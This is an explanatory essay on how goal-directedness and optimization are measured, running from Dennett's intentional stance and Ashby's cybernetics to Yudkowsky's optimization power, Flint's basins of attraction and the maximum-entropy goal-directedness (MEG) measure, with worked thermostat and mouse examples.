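# Behavioral Measures of Goal-Directedness and Outcome-Based Measures of Optimization

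## Two ways to ask whether a system is optimizing

Goal-directedness and optimization are overlapping ideas about systems that bring about some results rather than others. People apply both terms to animals, firms, control devices and trained AI systems. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure them, which fall into two families. Behavioral measures score how well an observer can predict a system's behavior by assuming that the system pursues a goal. Outcome-based measures score how improbable the system's results are, or how robust they are to disturbance, regardless of the behavior that produced them.

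A household thermostat illustrates both ways of asking whether a system is optimizing. When set to 20 °C, it closes a switch to turn on the boiler if the room falls below 19 °C, and opens the switch if the room rises above 21 °C. Someone who has never looked inside a thermostat can still ask two questions about it. Does assuming that it has the goal of keeping the room near 20 °C help predict when the switch will close? And does the room spend much more time near 20 °C than it would without the thermostat?

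In January, when the thermostat and boiler are working, the answer to both questions is yes. If the wire to the boiler breaks, the switch still closes in the cold and opens in the warm, as you would expect if it had a goal of 20 degrees, but the room freezes. The answers are reversed for a cellar under thick stone, because its temperature barely changes all year but assuming it has a goal doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

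### Prediction: Dennett's three stances

The best-known statement of the first question comes from the philosophy of mind. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) asked what it takes for something to have beliefs and desires, and answered by describing three strategies for predicting its behavior.

An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. An observer who takes the design stance ignores the material details and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This method fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and the observer then has to go back to physics. An observer who takes the intentional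 stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have given its place in the world, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. For the thermostat, the observer predicts that it will turn off the boiler as soon as it "believes" the room has reached the temperature it "wants".

Dennett's thesis was that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. He acknowledged that the thesis had won few converts. Behavioral measures need only a weaker claim, that predictive success justifies ascribing a goal to a system. They don't depend on whether having a goal involves anything more.

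An observer can predict a system well without knowing exactly what it will do. In a typical chess position, the rules allow many moves, but perhaps half a dozen are any good. An observer who assumes that the player wants to win often can't tell which move the player will choose, but can assign nearly all the probability to those few, which is already close to a statistical measure.

Dennett held that we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective matter. Robert Nozick had objected that Martians with a complete command of physics could predict every human movement without mentioning beliefs, which might suggest that goals exist only for a limited observer. Dennett replied that these Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors using particular finger movements and sounds, but indefinitely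 many other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Someone who tracks only the particles does not see that these movements are interchangeable.

A worse difficulty is that the strategy seems to succeed with everything. Dennett's example was the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett disqualified the lectern because these assumptions didn't help the audience predict anything they couldn't predict before. They already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

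The thermostat barely passes this test. Dennett called it about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. The same mechanism, attached to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in its workings ties its goal to heat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett proposed that such explanations are justified when they unify behavior that no single mechanistic explanation does. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. "It wants food" covers all of this behavior, while no single chemical explanation covers just that range. An ordinary thermostat does poorly by this standard because a short account of a sensor and a switch covers everything it does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) later used Dennett's stone and thermostat as test cases for a formal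 classifier, with the stone better explained by physics and the thermostat on the borderline.

### Results: feedback and regulation

The second question comes from engineering and physiology. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the field's founding paper to the war work of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who were trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. They then joined Arturo Rosenblueth in trying to make "purpose" a respectable scientific term.

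In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) considered only an object's inputs and outputs, not its inner structure. They called behavior purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, and defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with some other object or event. Under this definition, a torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully. A clock's movement is orderly and serves its owner's purpose, but it isn't purposeful behavior because the hands aren't moving toward a final condition.

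The paper strictly ties only "teleological" behavior, which is one part of purposeful behavior, to negative feedback. Later accounts often credit it with equating purpose and negative feedback. Negative feedback means that the remaining distance from the goal controls the output, so that the object corrects its own errors, as the thermostat does. The paper says that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback, but it immediately goes on to describe purposeful behavior without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for any signal from the frog to adjust.

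They also saw that feedback does not guarantee that a system reaches its goal. A machine built to chase a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal from the other side, and overshoot again by more, until it misses the light altogether. They compared this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth, and whose hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Both the machine and the patient are plainly aiming at something, but they would score zero on a measure that counted only results.

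The words "may be interpreted" made purpose depend partly on the observer, and the paper conceded that the definition was vague. The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized it for this and much else. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that he seemed to object to almost everything in the paper, including the use of "correlation" and the idea of a final condition.

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby defined adaptive behavior in a way that doesn't depend on an interpreter. He used the term "essential variables" for the quantities that must stay within certain limits if an animal is to live. A man's systolic blood pressure is one, unlike the length of his hair, because a drop from 120 millimeters of mercury to 30 will soon kill him. Behavior is adaptive, on Ashby's definition, if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. His first example was blood glucose.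 When it falls, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, the liver turns its stores into glucose, and the animal gets hungry and eats. When it rises too far, insulin causes the liver to remove glucose from the blood, the muscles and skin take up some more, and the kidneys excrete part of the rest. These mechanisms have little in common except that they hold blood glucose within a much narrower range than it would cover if nothing opposed the disturbance. Ashby considered this narrowing the objective form of the adaptation.

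In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) later turned this into a way of comparing regulators. He imagined a buyer choosing between two thermostatic water baths. The buyer tests each for a day against similar disturbances, then compares the temperature records. Model A's record wanders, while model B's stays nearly level. The buyer can tell that B is better without opening either casing, because B's record gives no information about which disturbances acted on the bath.

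An outcome-based measure does not depend on how a system achieves its outcome. Ashby compared the tortoise's shell to the skill of a fencer without armor. The shell does nothing, while the fencer must watch his opponent and match every move, yet both keep the essential variables where they would have been without the attack. An outcome-based measure therefore places both on the same scale. The fencer's actions provide plenty of data for a behavioral measure, but the shell provides almost none.

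### Where the traditions overlap

In practice the two questions often get the same answer, because when a system reaches the same end by many routes, an observer can predict the end without predicting the route. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* defines stability by what an observer can predict. If a disturbance pushes a thermostat set to 37 °C up to 40, an observer can predict that negative feedback will keep it between, for instance, 36 and 40 from then on. If one component is reversed, so that the thermostat increases errors, the only limit the observer can set on its future temperature is the melting point of the solder.

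Dennett reached the same conclusion starting from the intentional stance, which he said picks out patterns that absorb physical perturbations. In his example, a woman learns on the telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. An eavesdropper predicts that within the hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The eavesdropper knows nothing about the traffic or the near collision that the driver brakes to avoid, but the prediction holds because the driver corrects for such things. In their 1943 paper, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also connected feedback with foresight. They noted that a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is going to be, so it helps an observer predicting the cat to assume that the cat anticipates the mouse's movements.

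A recent theorem connects the two more closely. Conant and Ashby claimed that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it, but artificial life researchers later built many systems that perform tasks without any apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different version. Whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates in response to its senses. Any system that succeeds by Ashby's standard can therefore also be described in roughly Dennett's way. Virgo and colleagues account for the apparent counterexamples by stressing that the observer imposes the model from outside and that the model may be trivial. Since a trivial model predicts nothing new, the theorem doesn't establish whether the interpretation is any more useful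 for prediction than the one about the lectern.

In Ashby's example, a pendulum displaced to either side develops a force toward the center. Ashby was willing to call the behavior of any stable system "goal-seeking" for this reason. But an observer who knows a little mechanics can accurately predict the pendulum's motion without attributing a goal to it.

### The mathematical vocabulary

Answering either question with a number requires a few standard concepts, each of which the thermostat can illustrate. Suppose it now checks the temperature every ten minutes, classifies the room as cold or warm, and either turns the boiler on or leaves it off.

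A **policy** is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A new thermostat turns on the heat with probability 1 when the room is cold and 0 when it is warm. For a worn one with sticky contacts, those probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.1.

**Expected utility.** A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a policy's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome under the policy. Suppose a comfortable room at the next reading has utility 1 and an uncomfortable one has utility 0. In a cold room, firing the boiler leads to comfort with probability 0.8, and leaving it off does so with probability 0.1. The new thermostat always fires the boiler in a cold room, so its policy has an expected utility of 0.8. The worn one fires it with probability 0.9, so its policy has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 =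 0.73. Assigning 10 to discomfort and 30 to comfort would change these figures but not the order of the policies, which is why a utility function is fixed only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number.

**Bits and nats.** An event with probability p carries a surprise of −log₂ p bits. If an unheated room would be comfortable one hour in eight, finding it comfortable carries 3 bits, because halving 1 three times gives 1/8. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the same event carries ln 8, or about 2.08 nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Papers use different units, so their figures may need converting before they can be compared.

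**Entropy.** Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

In a cold room, the new thermostat's action is certain, so its entropy is 0 bits. The worn thermostat's action has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A device that chose by tossing a coin would have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two options.

Ashby used quantities of this kind to set a limit on regulation, which he called the law of requisite variety. If eight different disturbances can strike the room, and any given response of the boiler leads to a different temperature under each of them, then a boiler that never changes its response will produce eight different temperatures. With two responses available, on and off, the best possible regulator can reduce this to four. In logarithms, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses, here 3 −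 1 = 2 bits. Ashby also proved a version that uses entropies for disturbances that fluctuate constantly. He pointed out that the law does not depend on experiment or on the properties of matter, because it concerns only which arrangements of a table are possible.

**Kullback-Leibler divergence.** This is the average number of extra bits of surprise that an observer suffers by predicting with one distribution, Q, when another, P, is correct:

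D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

If someone expects a coin toss but observes the worn thermostat in a cold room, the divergence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits per reading. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. If someone expects the worn thermostat but observes a coin toss, it is about 0.74 bits.

A **causal graph** has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The thermostat's graph is a loop from room temperature to switch to boiler and back, with another arrow from the weather to room temperature. To **intervene** on a variable is to set it by hand, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Intervening can give a different result from observing. In a winter log, the boiler tends to be running when the room is cold, but forcing the boiler to run all afternoon makes the room hot.

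In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby gave a procedure for finding the causal arrows between variables, using a steam engine's governor as the example. The governor's weights spread apart as the engine speeds up, and the distance between them controls the flow of steam. If the flow of steam is held constant, changing the engine's speed still changes the distance between the weights, but changing the distance does not affect the speed. So there is an arrow from speed to distance and none directly back. Modern causal tests for agency also use interventions, to check whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. An ordinary, unmodified thermostat does badly on this check.

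### Why every measure needs a baseline

A lectern stays put, as it would if that were its goal, and a room is comfortable in a mild June with the boiler off. Neither fact is evidence of optimization, because we would expect both without optimization. Behavioral and outcome-based measures therefore both compare what is observed with a baseline, and their values depend on the baseline chosen. A behavioral measure uses a prediction of the system's behavior that assumes no goal. An outcome-based measure uses a default distribution, meaning the probabilities of the various outcomes if the system were absent or did nothing in particular.

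An observer who assumes that the worn thermostat aims at comfort, and who allows for one slip in ten, predicts its behavior in a cold room better than a coin-tossing baseline does, by the same 0.53 bits per reading. If the baseline is instead an observer who has learned the mechanical rule "fires nine times in ten when cold", assuming the goal does not improve the prediction, and the score is zero. The thermostat and its behavior are the same in both comparisons, so a behavioral score means little unless the baseline is known. Much of the disagreement over simple systems such as thermostats results from different choices of baseline.

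The baseline for outcomes depends on the surroundings. If the unheated room would be comfortable one hour in eight in January, a comfortable room counts as 3 bits of optimization. In May, when the unheated room is comfortable half the time, it counts as 1 bit. The thermostat's policy is the same in both months, and so is its behavioral score of 0.53 bits.

Ashby had to allow for this in his own law. One of his tables has five possible disturbances, but only three different outcomes occur when the regulator "does nothing", by which he meant that it makes the same move every time. He added a term to the law to subtract this narrowing, since it came from the environment.

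The more an observer assumes about a system in advance, the fewer bits of optimization remain to credit to it. *Draft: Introduction to Optimization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a rocket that carries samples from another planet back to Earth. The samples' arrival is very surprising if they could equally well have been anywhere in the volume of space that contains both planets. It is less surprising if the observer considers only outcomes that release the same energy as the fuel, and less still if the observer considers only orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site. The essay concludes that there is not always an objective way to choose among these starting assumptions.

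"Absent" can be just as ambiguous, since it requires a line between the system and everything else. Ashby thought such lines were partly arbitrary. When a mechanic with an artificial arm is trying to repair an engine, the arm may be counted as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery he is working on. The thermostat raises a similar problem. If an electrician takes it off the wall, the boiler will either never fire or never stop, depending on how he leaves the wires. A room at 20 degrees would probably be rare in both cases, but there is no reason to expect it to be equally rare.

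## A ball in a bowl and the second-best of eight outcomes: measuring optimization by results

### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

The thermostat's 3 bits in January and 1 bit in May come from a rule that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). To use it, an observer needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a default distribution over them. The observer adds up the default probabilities of every outcome at least as good as the one that occurred, then takes minus the base-2 logarithm of the total. If p is the default distribution and x is the outcome that occurred, the optimization power is

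OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), summing over every outcome y at least as good as x

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a system reaches the second-best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the default probability of doing at least that well is 2/8, which corresponds to 2 bits of optimization.

| Outcome reached | Default probability of doing as well | OP in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3 |
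| Second-best | 2/8 | 2 |
| Third-best | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth-best | 4/8 | 1 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 |

The outcomes don't have to be equally likely. Yudkowsky took logarithms because the probabilities are often tiny. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

An action usually leaves several outcomes possible. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Oldenziel, 2023) therefore scores an action by the average OP of its outcomes, weighted by how likely the action makes each of them. An action that always leads to the fourth-best outcome scores 1 bit. One that leads to the best outcome half the time and the worst the other half scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 bits. Yudkowsky had suggested scoring a plan by how rare its expected utility is among all possible plans, which requires a utility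 function and not only a ranking of outcomes.

With averaging, even an action that changes nothing, and so leaves the eight outcomes equally likely, scores about 1.09 bits, because every outcome except the worst scores above zero. Alex Altair, who wrote *Draft*, preferred to subtract the OP of the starting state from the OP of the final one. Staying in the same state then scores zero, moving from fourth-best to second-best scores 1 bit, and moving back scores −1.

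The formula also takes the ranking as given, and an observer who chooses the ranking afterwards can make anything look optimized. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page, lists among its difficult cases the claim that a system was aiming at exactly what happened, which one could make about any system. If someone flips a coin 30 times and then declares the resulting string the goal, the string scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky answered that describing the goal and the system's power should shorten the observer's total description of events. Naming a random string of 30 flips takes about 30 bits, so calling it a goal does not shorten the description. This is much the same test that Dennett applied to the lectern. An observer who has to infer the goal therefore needs some predictive success before a score for results means much.

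A high score is not always evidence of an optimizer, either. A reader pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that the formula sums a tail of probabilities, as a p-value does. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome worth 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

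Other readers wanted the score to reflect the difficulty of the search. A climber who finds the highest of many peaks seems more capable than one who walks up the only hill, even if each summit is an equally small part of its map. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring only the size of the target, since a problem that is hard for one searcher may be trivial for another.

### The ball in the bowl

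A ball placed at the center of a flat tray is in an improbable position, but the next bump will move it and nothing will bring it back. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines optimization by recovery from such bumps. He describes an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, toward a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it along the way.

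In a bowl 32 centimeters across, friction brings a ball to rest within a centimeter of the center. The basin is every position inside the rim, and the target is a disc with 1/256 of that area. The ball rolls back if someone pushes it 10 centimeters up the side, but not if someone knocks it over the rim, because it has then left the basin. The system still reaches the target if someone changes the ball's speed, but not if they change its shape, because a cube would stay wherever it landed.

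Flint's own version used a valley. He then added a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A fence across the slope would stop the ball from rolling down, but a capable robot would lift the ball over it. The system with the robot recovers from more kinds of disturbance, so Flint counted it as more strongly optimizing. It is also more fragile in some respects. One altered bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot, or reverse a sign in its code so that it carries the ball uphill.

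He proposed three scales for comparing such systems. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system survives, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly an observer can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on, as with the robot and the ball. A tree has little duality because no single part of it does the growing when it grows back after someone cuts off a branch. Retargetability is whether a tiny change would send the system toward a different target. Altering a few memory cells would do this to the robot, but no similarly small change would do it to a ball rolling downhill.

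The definition also applies to software. A short program can find the square root of two by starting at 1 and repeatedly adjusting its estimate to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, it still ends at 1.414. Flint described the basin as every number the computer can represent, but that is too broad, because the program settles on −1.414 if someone overwrites the estimate with −1.

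Many orderly systems fail Flint's test. If someone nudges a satellite, it stays in its new orbit. If someone moves one of several rolling billiard balls, the balls are likely to come to rest in a very different arrangement.

Measures of robustness and improbability can give different results for the same ball. Suppose the default is that the ball comes to rest at a random point on a flat tray as wide as the bowl. A ball within a centimeter of the center then scores 8 bits, whether it rolled there in a bowl or someone placed it there on a tray. Only the ball and bowl form an optimizing system, because the ball rolls back to the center when pushed. An observer whose default already includes the bowl expects the ball to end up at the center, so the score falls to zero, even though the system is just as robust.

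Flint acknowledged that his definition is close to that of an attractor, a standard concept in the mathematics of systems that change over time. The definition doesn't specify how much smaller the target must be than the basin. It also fits poorly with a program that minimizes a function by solving an equation in one step, because there is no intermediate estimate to disturb. One can still treat the computer's physical states as the path, but then the basin consists of working computers running the right code, and we learn little about the calculation.

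### Bottle caps and livers

A measure that compares results with and without a system can count inert objects as optimizers. Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) argues against defining how much a system optimizes a quantity by how much higher that quantity is than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. His first counterexample, from a conversation with Abram Demski, is the cap on a bottle of water. If an uncapped bottle would keep its water through a day in a rucksack one time in 64, the cap scores 6 bits of optimization. Filan saw the cap as only a rigid object, designed by someone who wanted the water to stay in.

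Filan didn't think this example was decisive, because Yudkowsky also required that the system have no better description that leaves out optimization, and "a rigid object of this shape" is such a description. But Filan was uneasy about relying on that requirement, since a system that optimizes badly, in ways anyone could predict from its source code, should presumably still count as an optimizer.

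His other example was his liver, which is far harder to describe than a bottle cap. Without it he would die and stop earning money, so his bank balance is much higher because of it. It still seems wrong to say the liver is optimizing his bank balance.

Flint answered both. The bottle cap has no basin larger than its target, because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, and nothing brings back a molecule that gets out. He rejected the question of whether the liver is the part that optimizes. A person who earns money despite obstacles is part of an optimizing system, and the liver is necessary to that system, but asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

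The reasoning that rules out the bottle cap as an optimizing system also rules out Ashby's tortoise shell, although the shell protects the animal as well as a fencer's skill would. A commenter on Filan's post suggested a way to distinguish passive from active protection. The commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on the bottle despite determined attempts to remove it. An ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances.

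Filan wanted a definition that referred to a system's internal workings, so that people could tell from an algorithm's code, before running it, whether it was an optimizer. In a later review of his post, he wrote that as far as he knew nobody had developed one.

He also found counterexamples in the other direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he adapted a thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which a person freely does something that a hidden device would have forced her to do anyway. Similarly, suppose an electrician installs a backup thermostat that takes over if the main one fails. The main thermostat controls the temperature by itself, but the room would be just as comfortable without it, so its OP is close to zero.

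### Gliders and eaters

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar tried to make Flint's terms precise in a very simple world. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells die or stay dead.

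Nothing on the board marks where an agent ends and its surroundings begin, so Krakovna and Kumar defined an operation that pastes a finite pattern of live cells into a context, meaning the rest of the board. A pattern is robust for a target within a set of contexts if, when it is pasted into any of them, the board eventually reaches a state in the target. Any disturbance must be part of the context from the start. For example, a context can contain a glider, a small pattern that travels across the board, on course to hit the agent some steps later.

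They then compared a few patterns with Flint's examples. A block, a square of four live cells, just persists, like the bottle cap. A glider resembles the satellite because a collision can redirect it and it doesn't return to its old course. An eater absorbs gliders coming toward it and ends up alone on the board, so they classed it with the ball in the valley. They also imagined a mobile eater that would look for patterns to consume, like the robot, but they didn't build one.

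These examples were worked out by hand, and the most instructive one was a mistake. Krakovna and Kumar first counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because it becomes empty again after a few cells that can't survive are added. They corrected this because any finite pattern recovers in the same way if such cells land in its empty areas, so by that criterion even the block would be an optimizing system.

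Excluding such cases requires a way to measure how large the set of contexts is and how small the target is. Krakovna and Kumar considered counting states, counting live cells, and using the length of the shortest program that describes the whole set, but found no clearly correct choice. Flint's definition therefore needs a measure of size instead of a default distribution.

They also suspected a trade-off between robustness and retargetability. A pattern that works as a computer can pursue many targets, depending on its input, so any context that alters the input can divert it from its current target.

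### Adding utilities

OP uses only the order of the outcomes. The second-best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. MacDermott and Oldenziel wanted a score that reflected this difference but stayed the same when someone shifts or rescales the utility function, because those changes have no meaning.

Earlier attempts failed this requirement. Altair tried measuring optimization by the growth rate of expected utility divided by its current value. In a before-and-after version, a boiler that raises expected utility from 0.1 to 0.8 scores 0.7/0.1 = 7, but adding 1 to every utility reduces the score to 0.64. John Wentworth showed how to turn any utility function into a probability distribution, so that maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the average surprise of the outcomes under that distribution.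 Each extra unit of utility then saves one bit, so doubling the utilities doubles the bits saved even though the system has not changed.

For their own measure, MacDermott and Oldenziel counted each utility from the worst outcome and calculated what share of the default total came from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. With eight equally likely outcomes worth 0 to 7, the second-best scores −log₂(13/28), or 1.11 bits. An impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score, but adding one worth −1,000 raises it to almost exactly 2 bits. They wrote that such additions could push the score as low as one liked, but in this example it rises toward the ordinary OP.

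In a follow-up later in 2023, they listed six formal requirements for a measure that takes a default distribution, an action and a utility function:

- Small changes to the probabilities or utilities should change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number should leave the score alone.
- Adding the same number to every utility should leave it alone too.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level should score zero.
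- An action with higher expected utility should score higher.
- Tossing a coin to choose between two actions should score the average of their scores.

They added an informal requirement that the measure be interesting and not weird. OP meets only some of the formal requirements. For example, if the second-best of eight outcomes improves until it ties with the best, the score for reaching the best drops suddenly from 3 bits to 2. An action that changes nothing scores 1.09 bits instead of zero. With as few as three outcomes, OP can give a higher score to the action with lower expected utility.

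Their Proposition 1 states that any measure meeting all six has the form

OP(a) = [expected utility under a − expected utility under the default] / s

where s is a positive scale that may depend on the default and the utility function, but not on the action. It could be the gap between the best and worst utilities, provided that they differ. The second-best outcome in the example would then score (6 − 3.5)/7, or 0.36.

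The proof relies mainly on the coin-toss requirement, which means that an action's score must be the average of some number attached to each outcome. Because the score must also rise whenever expected utility does, those numbers must rank all gambles as the utilities do. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, two sets of numbers that rank all gambles the same way can differ only by a shift and a positive rescaling. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged must score zero, so the shift is fixed and only the scale, set by s, remains to be chosen.

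So a measure that meets the formal requirements is expected utility with a new zero and new units. The two considered this moderately strong evidence that such a measure couldn't also be interesting, though they thought a clever choice of s might still reveal something. In *Draft*, Altair argued that a measure of optimization doesn't need utilities, because optimization only requires that a system's state move up an ordering. He saw utilities as a way to help an agent choose between gambles.

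### The least change that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the coin-toss requirement. His measure starts from how much an action disturbs the world, whether for better or worse, and uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the default distribution for this. The optimization in an action is then the smallest disturbance that would achieve at least the same expected utility:

OP(a) = min D(p‖p′), over every distribution p′ with expected utility at least as high as under a

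Suppose a robot makes a cold room comfortable and also repaints the walls. Repainting is a large change, but it doesn't add to the robot's score because some other distribution over outcomes achieves the same expected utility without it. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the magnitude of the score is the smallest disturbance that would restore expected utility to its default level.

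If a room would be comfortable one hour in eight by default, and a worn boiler raises this to 80 percent, the boiler scores 1.53 bits. Suppose someone tosses a coin each hour to decide whether to use the boiler or leave the room alone. The coin-toss requirement would give this policy 0.76 bits, but Garrabrant's measure gives it 0.38. So the measure has no scores for single outcomes that can be built up into the score of an action. This is a loss for anyone who hoped to copy information theory, where entropy is built up from the scores of single outcomes.

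The direction of the divergence also matters. With the formula as written, a boiler that made the room comfortable with certainty would score infinity, because it would rule out something the default allows. If the two distributions were swapped, it would score 3 bits, the same as under Yudkowsky's measure. Garrabrant's idea also allows other measures of disturbance.

### The choice of default

Garrabrant's measure, like Yudkowsky's, still needs a default, and the most persistent objection is to this dependence. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker complained that learning how a system works seems to make its output less optimized. Once a programmer knows where the optimization algorithm she wrote will end up, the result no longer surprises her, even though the algorithm hasn't changed.

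Altair replied that the measure is relative to a prior by design. It measures how surprised an observer would be if she assumed that no optimizer was present. Once she takes the algorithm into account, its success is no longer surprising, but that is a different calculation. Baker still thought that defining optimization this way was like defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair answered that OP measures the amount of optimization without defining it, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is.

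Altair's reply addresses the programmer's case. Suppose a room would be tidy one time in 2,048 without a cleaning robot and is always tidy with it. The robot then contributes 11 bits of optimization. Learning how the robot works doesn't change that figure, because the default probability describes the room without the robot, but learning more about the room can raise or lower it. An experimenter could estimate the figure without relying on anyone's beliefs by messing up two identical rooms many times and putting the robot in only one of them.

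A harder problem remains outside such experiments. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. An observer who counts all possible states equally will give getting a taco the same score in both places. The scores can differ if her default accounts for the surroundings, but to construct that default she must already know how hard it is to get a taco in each place, which is close to what she wanted to measure.

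## A mouse seeking cheese: maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, as a formal version of Dennett's intentional stance. MEG is the number of nats by which assuming that a system has a given goal improves the prediction of its actions. The baseline is the same system, in the same surroundings, choosing its actions at random, so the observer doesn't need to supply a default distribution.

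### Scoring one decision

In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of a row of squares, and a block of cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and turns toward it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1, so the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

To test whether "it wants the cheese" predicts this behavior, an observer has to work out what a mouse that wants cheese would do. She can't assume that it would always succeed, because then a single wrong turn would be infinitely surprising. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a separate model for each level of competence. For each achievable expected utility, they take the highest-entropy policy that achieves it. This policy is as random as it can be while still doing that well, so the observer assumes nothing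 about the mouse except how successful it is.

With a single decision, these policies all have the same form. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of that action), where β is the rationality parameter. For the mouse,

P(toward the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The probability is 0.5 when β is zero and approaches 1 as β grows. It is 0.8 when e^β is four times e^−β, which means β = ln 2.

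The observer now uses this policy to predict the real mouse. The mouse turns toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, with a surprise of 0.22 nats, and away from it 20 percent of the time, with a surprise of 1.61 nats. The average surprise is 0.50 nats. An observer who considered both directions equally likely would have a surprise of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, every time. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69 nats, because a policy with infinite β predicts it perfectly.

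In general, for a policy π,

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln π_β(action | situation) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π_β is the model policy, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all decisions. The average is over the real system's behavior, so an observer who has only recordings can average over them.

### Scoring a sequence of decisions

Most behavior involves more than one choice, and an early choice affects which later ones are available. MacDermott and colleagues give algorithms for Markov decision processes, which are environments where the next state depends only on the current state and action. In such an environment, each attainable expected utility has exactly one maximum-entropy policy, which they call soft-optimal.

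An observer finds it by working backward from the last decision, where the formula is the same as for the mouse. At each earlier decision, she values an action by its immediate utility plus the "soft" value of the state it leads to:

soft value of a state = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β × value of each action there)

An optimal planner would use only the value of the best action, whereas the soft value also rises with the number of good actions. Suppose β is 1, one room has actions worth 1 and 0, and another has two actions worth 1 each. The best action is worth 1 in both rooms, but the soft values are 1.31 and 1.69. A soft-optimal policy is more likely to choose the second room, because it can act randomly there without losing value.

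Only β remains to be found. The algorithm starts with some β, computes the soft-optimal policy, and compares its expected utility with that of the observed policy. It raises β if the observed policy does better and lowers β if it does worse. In the mouse example, the model policy has an expected utility of 0 at β = 0, while the mouse's policy has 0.6, so β rises. At β = 1 the model policy has 0.76, so β falls, and it settles at ln 2. Prediction quality has a single peak as β varies, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one. If the observed policy is optimal, β grows without bound, but the score still converges to a finite value.

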